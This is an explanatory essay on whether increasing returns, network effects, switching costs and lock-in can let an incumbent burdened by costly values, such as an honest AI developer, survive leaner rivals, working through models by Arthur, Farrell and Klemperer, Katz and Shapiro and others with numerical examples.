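# Can increasing returns protect a costly incumbent from leaner rivals?

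## What would it mean for increasing returns to protect a costly incumbent?

A product, firm or technology has increasing returns when the payoff from it rises as more people adopt it or as its makers produce more of it. Whoever is ahead then tends to get further ahead. Economists have studied this effect mostly in technology markets, where it may explain why some products last for decades after better ones appear. In artificial intelligence, increasing returns might likewise let a system or firm that holds to costly values, such as honesty, keep an early lead over competitors that don't. In both settings, the incumbent is the firm, system or standard that already holds most of the market, and a rival is a competitor without the incumbent's extra cost. A rival is lean if avoiding that cost is its only advantage.

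### Where increasing returns come from

Nineteenth-century economists assumed diminishing returns, the opposite of increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur uses coffee as an example in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996). A plantation that keeps expanding must eventually plant less suitable land, so its costs rise, and many plantations end up sharing the market.

Software differs in that its average cost keeps falling as more copies are sold. Arthur puts Microsoft's cost for the first disk of Windows at $50 million and for each later disk at $3. The average cost is then $53 a disk after a million copies and $4 after fifty million, so a newcomer with an equally good program has to start with a higher average cost. Kenneth Arrow, in his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, contrasts such static returns to scale with learning by using or doing. A large storage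 tank needs less steel per liter than a small one, however many tanks have been built before. With learning, a manufacturer's costs depend on how many units it has already made, so an early start can turn into a cost advantage.

On the user's side, increasing returns take the form of network effects, in which a product is worth more to each user when others use it or make things for it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone is directly more useful when more people own telephones. Computer owners benefit indirectly from other owners, who attract programmers to write software for the machine. Buyers want to join the network they expect others to join, so a network that people expect to win tends to win for that reason. A market tips when it moves rapidly to one option once that option is far enough ahead.

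A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or learning by moving from one product to another, such as the frequent-flyer rewards given up by changing airlines. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to a buyer's wish for his own purchases to fit together, and network effects to the wish to fit in with other people's. A switching cost therefore holds existing customers but does nothing to attract a first-time buyer. It can even help a rival, because a firm with many captive customers has reason to charge high prices, and if it must charge everyone the same price, new buyers will find the rival cheaper. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares and increase small ones. In a market that keeps adding users, a costly incumbent probably needs network effects or falling unit costs as well.

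### Path dependence, lock-in and selection

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses the width of railway track as an example. On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson, the English engineer behind the earliest modern railways, had worked with that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. Most engineers since then have favored a broader width, but new lines nearly always matched the width of neighboring lines so that trains could run from one company's track to the next.

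Lock-in is a state in which users stay with one option because none of them would gain by leaving alone. Stephenson's gauge has persisted, though none of the original equipment is still in use, because a railway almost never replaces its track and its trains at the same time, and each new piece has to fit what remains. Even a company that converted everything at once would have neighbors on the old gauge. All the companies together might gain from a change that no company could afford to make alone. Lock-in is rarely absolute, as Farrell and Klemperer remark, and Arthur thinks it lasts only as long as the wave of technology that produced it.

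Arthur's best-known case is the personal computer. CP/M, an early operating system, was well established by 1979. In 1980 Microsoft made a deal to supply DOS for IBM's new PC, software firms such as Lotus wrote programs for it, and DOS came to dominate although computer professionals derided it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, had modeled how chance events can steer a market to an option that is not necessarily the efficient one. But CP/M was the incumbent, and increasing returns did not protect it. Alfred Marshall, the economist, speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Arthur quotes this remark in *Increasing Returns* alongside the example of Facebook and Myspace, although Myspace had the good start and still lost to Facebook.

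Selection is the process by which options that grow faster displace those that grow more slowly, whether or not anyone wants the result. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the spread of farming this way. Farming extracts more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies supported larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi raises the possibility that, in the long run, agents that use all their resources to make more copies of themselves will gradually displace agents that want resources for any other purpose.

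### What values cost

Value overhead is the competitive disadvantage an agent or firm has because of its values. Its size, c, is the fraction of performance lost, so an agent with c = 5% achieves 95% of what an otherwise identical agent without those values would. For example, a construction firm that refuses to pay bribes has a value overhead wherever officials sell permits.

With AI systems, this disadvantage is easy to confuse with what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra work developers may need to do to point a system at good values, partly because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. Better techniques could in principle remove that work, but even if they worked perfectly, the values themselves can still put the system at a disadvantage. A system that refuses to lie loses the deals that only a lie would win. If it cares about protecting human beings, it has something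 fragile to defend. If it cares whether its successors share its values, it must spend effort checking them that an indifferent competitor saves.

There is an argument that these costs should be close to zero. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) discussed the idea that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their competitors use. The name comes from a mathematical proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. In a case closer to AI, one agent wants human welfare and another wants only paperclips, but both first need money, energy and computers. The agent that wants human welfare can gather these exactly as the other does, and the two differ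 only in what they finally make.

Carl Shulman described an extreme version on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). Two civilizations start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can wait. Their probes race outward just as the Locusts' do, but carry a few extra instructions to start producing welfare once there is nowhere left to reach. He estimates that these instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts have traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the random variation from meteorite impacts or the spacing of stars. One reader objected that the plan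 takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

However, waiting works only for some values. An agent can wait until the competition is over to decide how to use its resources, but it can't postpone a rule about how to compete, such as a firm's commitment to honesty, because that rule applies during the competition.

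Locust-like values raise a separate difficulty. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy as fuel made the next journey 1% faster. A Locust would lose nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy, but an agent with plans for the galaxy would lose what it was racing for. Two agents with such plans could agree to leave galaxies alone, but a Locust would have no reason to join them. Shulman thinks the damage would be limited. He expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too wherever this increased the total they could eventually put to good use, and to stop as the universe filled up. Much depends on the physics of space travel, and a small positive c seems hard to rule out.

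### The baseline without increasing returns

Suppose, then, that c is positive and that increasing returns are absent. The incumbent and a lean rival both grow exponentially. Choose the unit of time so that the rival's growth rate is 1, which makes the incumbent's growth rate 1 − c. If R and I are the sizes of the rival and the incumbent, and R₀ and I₀ their sizes at the start, then

ln(R/I) = ln(R₀/I₀) + ct.

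When two populations grow exponentially, the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes changes linearly over time, and the slope is the difference between their growth rates. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* gives the general derivation for two competing cell lines. Biologists call the slope the selection coefficient, and epidemiologists use it too. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* applied it to Covid variants in France over 21-day windows, each long enough for more than four generations of infection.

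With equal starting shares, the odds start at 1, so their logarithm starts at zero. The rival holds 99% of the market when the odds reach 99, which happens at t = ln 99 / c. For c = 5%, that is 4.595 / 0.05, or about 92 time units. A smaller cost delays the result, but the rival eventually displaces the incumbent at any positive cost. The table gives the number of time units until the lean rival holds 99%.

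| Incumbent's starting share | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 92 | 23 |
| 90% | 679 | 136 | 34 |
| 99% | 919 | 184 | 46 |

A head start does little to protect the incumbent here. An incumbent that begins with 99% of the market lasts only twice as long as one that begins with half, because survival time depends on the logarithm of the initial lead. The market as a whole doesn't have to grow for this to hold. If crowding lowers both growth rates by the same amount, the difference between them is still c.

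"Eventually" can mean a long time, though. If competitors double every year, a time unit is about 1.44 years, and a rival with a 5% advantage needs about 133 years to go from half the market to 99%. If they grow at a steady 5% a year, it needs about 1,800. In Shulman's example, a penalty of one part in a trillion has no time to add up, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are potentially reachable. In a universe with endless resources in every direction, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything because of the same penalty.

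Costly practices can therefore survive for a while even without increasing returns. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that competition is weak now because most people live far above subsistence, and because technology changes too fast for selection to finish at any one level. This makes it harder to tell from history whether an incumbent that still leads despite its costs has some protection or is just early in its decline.

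The straight line also depends on assumptions. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* states that, in asexual populations, the difference in growth rates gives the speed of selection only if selection does not depend on density and the types do not interact. Estimates of those growth rates from sparse populations also assume that there are no Allee effects. An Allee effect, roughly biology's version of increasing returns, occurs when individuals do better with more of their own kind around.

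Increasing returns violate the assumption because they make each competitor's growth rate depend on its size. Let b be the amount by which this raises the incumbent's growth rate above the rival's. The odds then shift toward the rival at rate c − b, so the incumbent gains on the rival despite its cost if b is larger than c. Arthur writes that a new product often has to be two or three times better in some dimension to displace a locked-in one. Taken literally, that would let an incumbent keep its position with a c of between a half and two thirds. But he offers it as a rule of thumb and gives one example, the failure of the NeXT workstation in a market that Sun and Hewlett-Packard already dominated.

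The sign of b depends on which competitor is ahead. A costly competitor facing a larger, lean rival is held back by both its own overhead and the rival's size advantage, so it should disappear sooner than the exponential baseline predicts. Do increasing returns overturn the baseline prediction, and if so, only for a costly competitor that already has a large enough lead?

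## How can a market settle on the worse of two options?

Increasing returns favor whichever option is ahead, so a costly option has to get ahead before they can protect it. It may do so by luck. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no habit of keeping left or right. Once enough drivers keep to one side, everyone else does the same. A dog running into the road might determine which side that is. The winning side need not be the better one, and once everyone uses it, a small reward for driving on the other side would not persuade anyone to switch.

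Economists had long known that such situations have several possible outcomes, but they had no good way to work out how one of them comes about. Some disliked the whole subject. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls a lunch in 1987 at which one Berkeley economist told him that increasing returns didn't exist. Another said that if they did, "we couldn't allow them", because every small industry would want a hand-out. Arthur drew on physics and molecular biology for his solution. He let chance pick the outcome and studied the process step by step. He spent six years trying to get his paper into journals before one published it in 1989. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts over 13,000 citations since.

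### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, and choose A or B for good. They know what each technology would pay them at that moment. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. If nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

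| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is what an R adopter would get from A if nobody had chosen it before, and r is what each past adoption adds for that type. The other symbols are defined the same way. At the outset, R types prefer A and S types prefer B, so aR is larger than bR and bS is larger than aS.

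An R adopter abandons A when B pays more, that is, when bR + r·nB > aR + r·nA. Rearranging gives

nB − nA > (aR − bR)/r.

By the same steps, an S adopter abandons B when

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

Each adopter's choice depends only on how many more adopters one option has than the other. Suppose there are two types of adopter, R and S. At the start, R types get a payoff of 20 from A and 10 from B, while S types get 10 from A and 20 from B. Each adoption of an option then adds 1 to its payoff for later adopters. If ties go to the leader, R types switch to B once it is 10 adopters ahead, and S types switch to A once it is 10 ahead.

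Until then, everyone follows their own taste. The lead moves one step toward A when an R type arrives and one step toward B when an S type does. Arthur supposes an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people's machines wear out. The unknown details behind that order are the "historical small events" of his title. To this observer, the lead looks like a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. The random walk ends when the lead reaches 10 in either direction, because both types then choose the leader and each choice adds to the lead. Such a boundary is called an absorbing barrier. The walk is certain to reach one eventually, after 100 adoptions on average in this example, and each technology wins half the time.

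If each adoption instead lowers the payoff, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, the market splits almost evenly. R types switch to B when A gets too far ahead, and S types switch to A when B does. These barriers keep the lead from getting much beyond 10, so after a thousand adoptions A's share is within about half a percentage point of 50%. With constant returns there are no barriers and nobody switches. The lead can get larger, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. It is about 32 after a thousand and 1,000 after a million, so the shares again approach one half.

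Arthur compares the three cases on four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Adopters never pass over options that would have paid more than those they took | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Flexibility | A small tax or subsidy can always affect some later choices | Yes | No | No |
| Predictability | The observer can forecast the eventual market shares | Yes | Yes | No |
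| Ergodicity | Different orders of arrival lead to the same shares | Yes | Yes | No |

A market with constant returns isn't flexible, because each type of adopter prefers its own technology by a fixed margin, and a subsidy smaller than that margin won't change anyone's choice. With increasing returns, an observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

Arthur did not think every market works like this. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because mills had access to different qualities of cotton. Where increasing returns operate, he expected history to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that were as good as the winners. For instance, a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral has hands that turn anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. But he left open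 how much of the economy the model describes.

### What an overhead does to the odds

Now give A an overhead of 2, so that every adopter gets 2 less from it. R types prefer A by only 8 at the outset, and S types prefer B by 12. B therefore takes the market once it is 8 ahead, while A has to get 12 ahead. Each step of the walk is as likely to go up as down, so the expected lead stays at zero. If p is A's chance of winning, then

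12p − 8(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 8/20, or 40%. Other overheads work out as follows.

| Overhead on A | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 8 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

So a costly option can win quite often if its overhead is small compared with the differences in people's tastes. At an overhead of 10, R types no longer prefer A even at the start, so A can't win by luck. A head start helps in the same way as luck. Each adopter in A's initial lead adds five percentage points to its chance of winning, so a lead of 2 cancels an overhead of 2.

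From a level start, stronger increasing returns would end the contest sooner without changing A's chances. If each adoption added 2 to the payoff instead of 1, the barriers would be 4 and 6 adoptions away. A would still win 40% of the time, but the contest would last 24 adoptions on average instead of 96. A head start would help more, however, because a lead of 2 adoptions would give A a 60% chance of winning, compared with 50% under the weaker returns.

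A would do better on average under constant returns. R types would keep choosing it despite the overhead, so it would hold half the market indefinitely. Under increasing returns, A instead has a 40% chance of taking the whole market and a 60% chance of being shut out. Arthur's model also differs from the baseline of exponential growth, in which a competitor's growth depends on its own size and performance, and any overhead eventually drives it out. In Arthur's model, new adopters keep arriving from outside, and half of them prefer A.

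The 40% depends heavily on that even split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers, which comes from the gambler's ruin problem in probability. If q is the ratio of S types to R types, A's chance with an overhead of 2 is (1 − q⁸)/(1 − q²⁰). With 55% S types and 45% R types, that is about 7%. Even without any overhead, A would win only 12% of the time. A can still win by luck when it has a small fixed overhead, but it seldom wins when most arrivals favor its rival.

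If the overhead were a fraction of the entire payoff, including the part that comes from other adopters, it would grow as both technologies spread, and a long, close race would favor B.

### Dislodging the winner

Suppose luck has put A 100 adoptions ahead, and its overhead is still 2. An S adopter now prefers A by 88, and an R adopter prefers it by 108. Any further cost below 88 changes nobody's choice. Between 88 and 108, S types go back to B, so each adoption again depends on which type happens to arrive. Every newcomer chooses B only if the further cost exceeds 108. Both thresholds rise one for one with A's lead, so a cost that would have eliminated A at the start soon makes no difference.

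Arthur concludes that there is little room between a subsidy too small to revive a technology that has fallen behind and one large enough to drive out the leader. A government that clearly favors one outcome does best to intervene at the start.

In simulations with 20,000 adopters, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, found that lock-in usually survived even when they changed the strength of the network effects by orders of magnitude. The threshold formula suggests why. If A is 5,000 adopters ahead and past adoptions lose 99% of their value to S types, the lead needed to hold those types rises from 10 to 1,000, which is still only a fifth of A's lead. When Dolfsma and Leydesdorff forced a break-out with even larger changes, the market generally switched entirely to the other technology. Only a large enough market could return to a balance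 between the two.

The model probably exaggerates how safe the leader is, because it assumes past adoptions count forever. That assumption may be reasonable for engineering experience, which accumulates, but users of a network can leave it.

### When the winner is worse for everyone

In the two-type model, a win for A disappoints S types and pleases R types, so unless the overhead is large, neither technology is plainly worse. Arthur used different payoffs, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, to show that everyone can lose. In his example, all adopters have the same tastes. The payoff from A is 10 for the first adopter and rises by 1 after every ten adoptions, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 3.

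The first adopter picks A because it returns 10 and B returns only 4. This makes A still more attractive to the next adopter, and so on. After 90 adoptions, a newcomer gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if the earlier adopters had chosen B. Over a hundred adopters, A yields 1,450 in total, while B would have yielded 1,750. This happens because nobody has a reason to go through B's unrewarding early stage for the benefit of later adopters. Luck plays no part, since the adopters are identical and their order makes no difference.

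An owner of B would have such a reason. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* points out that the owner could pay early adopters to choose B and recover the money from later ones. A's owner could also make offers, but B creates more total value, so its owner can bid higher. The paper puts the most that A's owner could spend at 1,450 and the most that B's owner could spend at 2,090, though the second figure seems to include one more step of the payoff table than the first. Arthur's model excludes this bidding by assuming that nobody owns or prices either technology.

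Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often persist and that people may regret them. They object to calling the result a market error unless somebody could have known about the better option and brought it about at a worthwhile cost. In that case, they argue, somebody would usually have seen the profit in doing so. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor with new technologies. Paul David, the economic historian known for his study of the QWERTY keyboard, had made a similar point, that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs of the alternatives. Both sides may be right, because they are mostly arguing about whether to blame the market, and a costly option can win because nobody knew better whether or not the market is to blame.

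The payoffs to Arthur's adopters also depend only on earlier choices, not later ones. Adopters can't wait for a technology to improve, because their old machines have already failed. If they could wait, Liebowitz and Margolis note, everyone would prefer to adopt last and neither technology would get started.

With a standard, by contrast, people benefit from those who join later, so they have to guess what others will do. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if everyone knows the payoffs and expects more than thirty adopters, everyone will choose B. That outcome is stable, but so is everyone choosing A, because someone who expects all the others to choose A would get only 4 by choosing B alone. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman 1989) contrasts two accounts of how an economy ends up in one such outcome, which may be determined by its starting position or by self-fulfilling expectations.

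In his 1989 article, Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. When A has a modest lead, people may conclude that it will win and count its future adopters along with its past ones. S types then give up on B sooner than they otherwise would. If a technology has a well-known overhead, people may expect it to lose from the beginning, and it could then fail even without bad luck in the order in which adopters arrive.

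### When returns level off

In the model, payoffs rise without limit, which is true of few real technologies. Arthur noted that if learning stops and returns level off, the market gradually becomes more like one with constant returns, and both technologies can share it.

A cap on increasing returns limits a costly option more than its rival. If A again has an overhead of 2, and only the first 10 adoptions of each technology add to its payoff, neither technology can gain an advantage of more than 10 from past adoptions. B needs an advantage of only 8 to win over the R types, so it can still take the whole market. A needs 12 to win over the S types, so it can at best share the market.

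If only the first 50 adoptions raise a technology's payoff, A can still take the whole market, but its protection stops growing with its lead. A total overhead of more than 40 on A then sends the S types to B, even if nobody has adopted B before. Each new adopter raises B's payoff while A's stays the same, so the R types soon leave A too.

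## How large a cost can an established network survive?

In Arthur's model, each adopter makes one permanent choice, but users of a real network can leave. An incumbent's survival therefore depends on how large its cost can become before they leave.

### What it takes to make users leave

Suppose a network is worth a to each user when everyone is on it, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of users who leave. The switching cost is s. The incumbent has a cost that makes its product worth c less to every user, and a rival offers the same product without that cost. All three amounts cover the same period, such as the few years a user expects to keep the product.

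If everyone else stays, a user who stays gets a − c, ignoring whatever both products offer on their own. A user who leaves alone gets no network benefit and incurs a cost of s. A user is therefore better off leaving alone only if c > a + s.

A bloc with a share f of the users loses less by leaving than a single user would, because it takes a network worth af with it. It gains by leaving if c > a(1 − f) + s. Once the bloc has gone, the incumbent's network is worth a(1 − f) and the rival's is worth af, so the next individual leaves if c > a(1 − 2f) + s. If everyone moves at once, nobody loses any network value, and c only has to exceed s. With a = 10, s = 1 and f = 0.3, the thresholds are as follows.

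| Who is deciding | Leaves if | Threshold for c |
|---|---|---|
| One user, alone | c > a + s | 11 |
| A bloc of 30%, moving together | c > a(1 − f) + s | 8 |
| One user, after the bloc has left | c > a(1 − 2f) + s | 5 |
| Everyone together | c > s | 1 |

The same incumbent can survive a cost of nearly 11 or barely 1, depending on how well its users coordinate. If the network and the product's own features are each worth 10, the total value is 20, and the two thresholds are value overheads of 55% and 5%.

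*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) describes this kind of lock-in as a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient. Nobody gains by changing alone, though another outcome would be better for everyone. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of Intel, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better". Taken literally, the rule would let an incumbent survive an overhead of 90%. It would be right for a lone user with no switching costs if the network made up nine tenths of the product's value.

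### What people expect others to do

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, made expectations central to the theory. Buyers in their model guess how large each network will be, and firms compete for buyers given those guesses. In equilibrium the guesses are correct, but more than one outcome can meet this condition.

In a market made up entirely of new users, no one has switching costs. If users expect a share x of the market to join the incumbent, they expect a benefit of 10x − c from joining it and 10(1 − x) from joining the rival, so they choose the incumbent if x is more than ½ + c/20. With a cost c of 2, they must expect it to get over 60% of the market, and with a cost of 6, over 80%. Because the users are all alike, they all make the same choice, so the expectation that either network will win the whole market is self-fulfilling. Above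 a cost of 10, they choose the rival even if they expect everyone else to join the incumbent.

Gandal (2002) points out in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* that people base such expectations partly on how many others already use a product. An established network therefore usually starts with expectations in its favor.

### Excess inertia and excess momentum

Excess inertia occurs when users stay with an old technology even though they would gain in total by switching. Excess momentum occurs when they switch even though this leaves them worse off in total. In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that excess inertia can disappear if users decide one after another and know each other's payoffs.

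Suppose the incumbent's cost is 6. If the bloc of 30% moved to the rival and nobody followed, it would lose 2. But it knows that individuals will follow, because their threshold is only 5, so it can leave and end up with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 10 − 6 = 4. With more groups, each can reason backward from the last one, which would certainly join the rest. In theory, any cost above s is then enough to dislodge the incumbent.

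Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing when there are two groups but not when there are many. A first mover who would lose heavily if no one followed should not rely on a long chain of other people's reasoning, and the argument fails if people won't rely on it. Large users make the best leaders, since fewer others have to follow them. The internet provider AOL was one such user, and its choice of browser mattered in the contest between Netscape and Microsoft.

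Inertia returns when people are uncertain about each other. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin 2016) gives the 1985 model specific payoffs for a laboratory experiment. Two players each get 7 if both stay on the old platform, and a player who stays while the other moves gets 5. Each player also has a private number between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. A player who moves alone gets that number, and if both move, each gets their own number plus 2. A player can move immediately or wait one round to see what the other does, but can't move back.

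Players with numbers below 3 never move, because they get a higher payoff by staying, even if they are left behind. Those between 3 and 6 follow but don't lead, and those above 6 lead. At exactly 6, leading and waiting are equally good. A leader has a 70% chance that the other player follows, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. A player who waits has a 40% chance that the other leads, so the expected payoff is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7, which is also 7.4.

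Two players whose numbers are both 5.5 would get 7.5 each by moving together, but neither leads, so both get 7. Among pairs who would both gain from a joint move, 4% fail to move in this way. If the payoff from moving alone is halved, players lead only when their number is above about 7.3, and the failure rate rises to 21%. The old platform can then survive even if it is worse for both players by as much as 2.3, compared with 1 before. Letting the players announce their preferences first removes this failure in theory, though people in the experiment were more reluctant to lead than predicted.

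The same game can produce excess momentum. When a player with 6.1 leads, a player with 3.1 follows. The leader's payoff rises from 7 to 8.1, but the follower's falls from 7 to 5.1, so their total drops from 14 to 13.2.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found both effects where a change has to be gradual. Early switchers bear most of the temporary cost of incompatibility. In the example with a = 10 and s = 1, suppose that everyone else follows the first user after a fifth of the period. The first user loses 2 in network value and pays 1 to switch, so switching first is better than staying if c is above 3. That is far below the 11 needed if nobody followed, but this user would do better still if somebody else went first. Farrell and Klemperer compare such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator.

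Excess momentum arises when new users choose a rival without counting the loss to committed users who can't follow. Suppose half the users are new and the other half are committed to the incumbent. If the new users all choose the rival, each gets 5 instead of 10 − c, so they leave if c exceeds 5. But each committed user also loses 5, so the switch makes users better off in total only if c exceeds 10. An incumbent with a cost of 7 would therefore lose its new users even though everyone together would be better off if they stayed. The danger is greatest in a fast-growing market, where new users soon outnumber old ones.

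### Converters and multihoming

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways people can end up with products that work together: adopting one product without coordinating, negotiating in a standards committee, following a leader, or connecting different products through converters or multihoming. A committee could bring everyone's threshold down to s, but its members may each hold out for the standard they prefer. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that stronger vested interests cause longer delays.

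A converter lets users of one product reach users of another. If it preserves 80% of the value of contacts across the two networks, a lone user who leaves the incumbent loses 2 instead of 10, and the threshold falls from 11 to 3.

A converter also helps users who stay behind. Suppose 70% of users have already left. Without a converter, the remaining users' network is worth 3 and the rival network is worth 7, so they would pay 1 to switch even if the incumbent's cost, c, were zero. With a converter, the two networks are worth 8.6 and 9.4, and switching is worthwhile only if c is above 0.2. A converter can therefore preserve part of an incumbent's market, but only if the incumbent's cost is very small.

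Sen, Jin and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, studied users who value quality differently and can switch freely. Converters sometimes saved a technology that would otherwise have vanished, but better converters could also reduce the market share of one technology or both. In some cases users kept switching back and forth, which never happened without converters. In one example, a video-conferencing service offers cheap standard equipment that can also display high-definition signals. Many customers may then choose the standard equipment, but if all of them do, nobody will send high-definition video.

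Multihoming, or using both products at once, removes most of the risk of moving first. Users who keep their old accounts keep their contacts, so the only burden is the trouble and expense of running both. Software firms can also multihome by adapting a program to two operating systems. An incumbent may respond with exclusive contracts that stop suppliers from serving a rival.

### What the owner of a better product can do

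A rival's owner can also pay people to move. When c = 6, it is 2 below the threshold at which the bloc of 30% would leave, which is 8. If the owner pays each member of the bloc slightly more than 2, the bloc leaves and everyone else follows without payment. If a product has two kinds of user, the owner can "divide and conquer" by subsidizing one kind and charging the other. A console maker, for example, might sell consoles cheaply to attract players, then charge the developers who want to reach them.

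*Let the Right “One” Win* (Weyl and White, 2014) argues that such pricing makes inefficient lock-in much rarer than Arthur's model implies. Its main device is an insulating price, which rises with the number of users so that nobody has to guess what others will do. With c = 6, staying on a full incumbent network is worth 4. Suppose the rival charges 10x − 5, where x is its current share of users. The first user receives 5, and once everyone has joined, each pays 5. After switching costs, joining the rival is worth 4 however many people join. If the rival charges slightly less, users are better off leaving the incumbent whatever others do.

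This is expensive when the incumbent's cost is small. With c = 2, the corresponding price is 10x − 9, which stays below zero until 90% of users have joined and never rises above 1. The owner may be able to raise prices sooner, because the incumbent becomes less attractive as people leave, but must still pay a larger subsidy for a smaller reward when the incumbent's cost is lower.

Weyl and White accept that a rival needs enough capital to cover early losses and a way to profit from success later. If it lacks the capital, investors must be able to tell that its product is better. They cite work by Katz and Shapiro in which lock-in tends to occur when nobody owns the technologies, but not when they are proprietary. Their example is Esperanto, which is easier to learn than English but has at most 10 million speakers. Britain and the United States had reasons to promote English, while nobody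 stood to profit from Esperanto.

They also point to the decline of AltaVista, AOL, Blockbuster and Myspace. These cases show that incumbents can fall, but not whether insulating prices caused their decline or how many inferior incumbents survived.

### When both owners can cut prices

The incumbent can sell below cost too. *Regulating Platform Competition* describes how this may preserve a low-quality incumbent if consumers expect others to join it. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. Whether a better rival wins depends on how much each owner would spend to gain future profits.

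Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel (2013) modeled this contest in *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities*. In their model, all users are alike, have no switching costs and choose a platform each period. They expect the previous winner to win again, and join it unless the other platform would be better even for someone joining alone. Each platform's owner values a dollar of profit next period at δ dollars today, so a patient owner has a δ close to 1.

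Suppose again that the full network is worth 10. In a single period the incumbent wins if its cost is below 10. With two periods, the winner of the first has expectations on its side in the second, when the incumbent would earn 10 − c per user and the rival 10 + c. The rival's owner can therefore afford a larger subsidy in the first period. The incumbent starts with an advantage of 10 − c, so it wins if

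10 − c + δ(10 − c) > δ(10 + c),

or c < 10/(1 + 2δ). For T periods, the limit is 10(1 − 2δ)/(1 − (2δ)ᵀ), except when δ is exactly ½. The table gives the largest cost the incumbent can survive.

| Periods of competition | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.02 |

If the contest is long but has a known end, a patient rival beats an incumbent with almost any overhead. Without a known end, the incumbent survives at δ = 0.4 only if its overhead is below 2. At δ = 0.9, the rival is certain to win only if the overhead is above 8. Below that, either platform can win, depending on what the owners expect of each other.

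In one such equilibrium, the rival's owner expects the incumbent to win back any users it loses, so the owner offers no subsidies. This expectation is reasonable because winning them back would be profitable. With c = 2, an incumbent that had lost the market would have to sell at 12 below cost for one period to regain it, but would then earn 8 per user in every later period, which is worth 72 today.

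Switching costs alone protect the incumbent better than the network effect when owners are impatient, but worse when they are patient. Halaburda and colleagues replaced the network effect with a switching cost s and let owners charge new and existing customers different prices. The incumbent then survived only if c was below s(1 − δ). With s = 10 and δ = 0.4, that limit is 6, compared with 2 under the network effect. At δ = 0.9, it is only 1, compared with nearly 8. A buyer who faces only a switching cost needn't worry about what others will do, so the incumbent loses the protection that expectations gave it. But a buyer who switches would also find it costly to leave the rival, and therefore demands a better offer.

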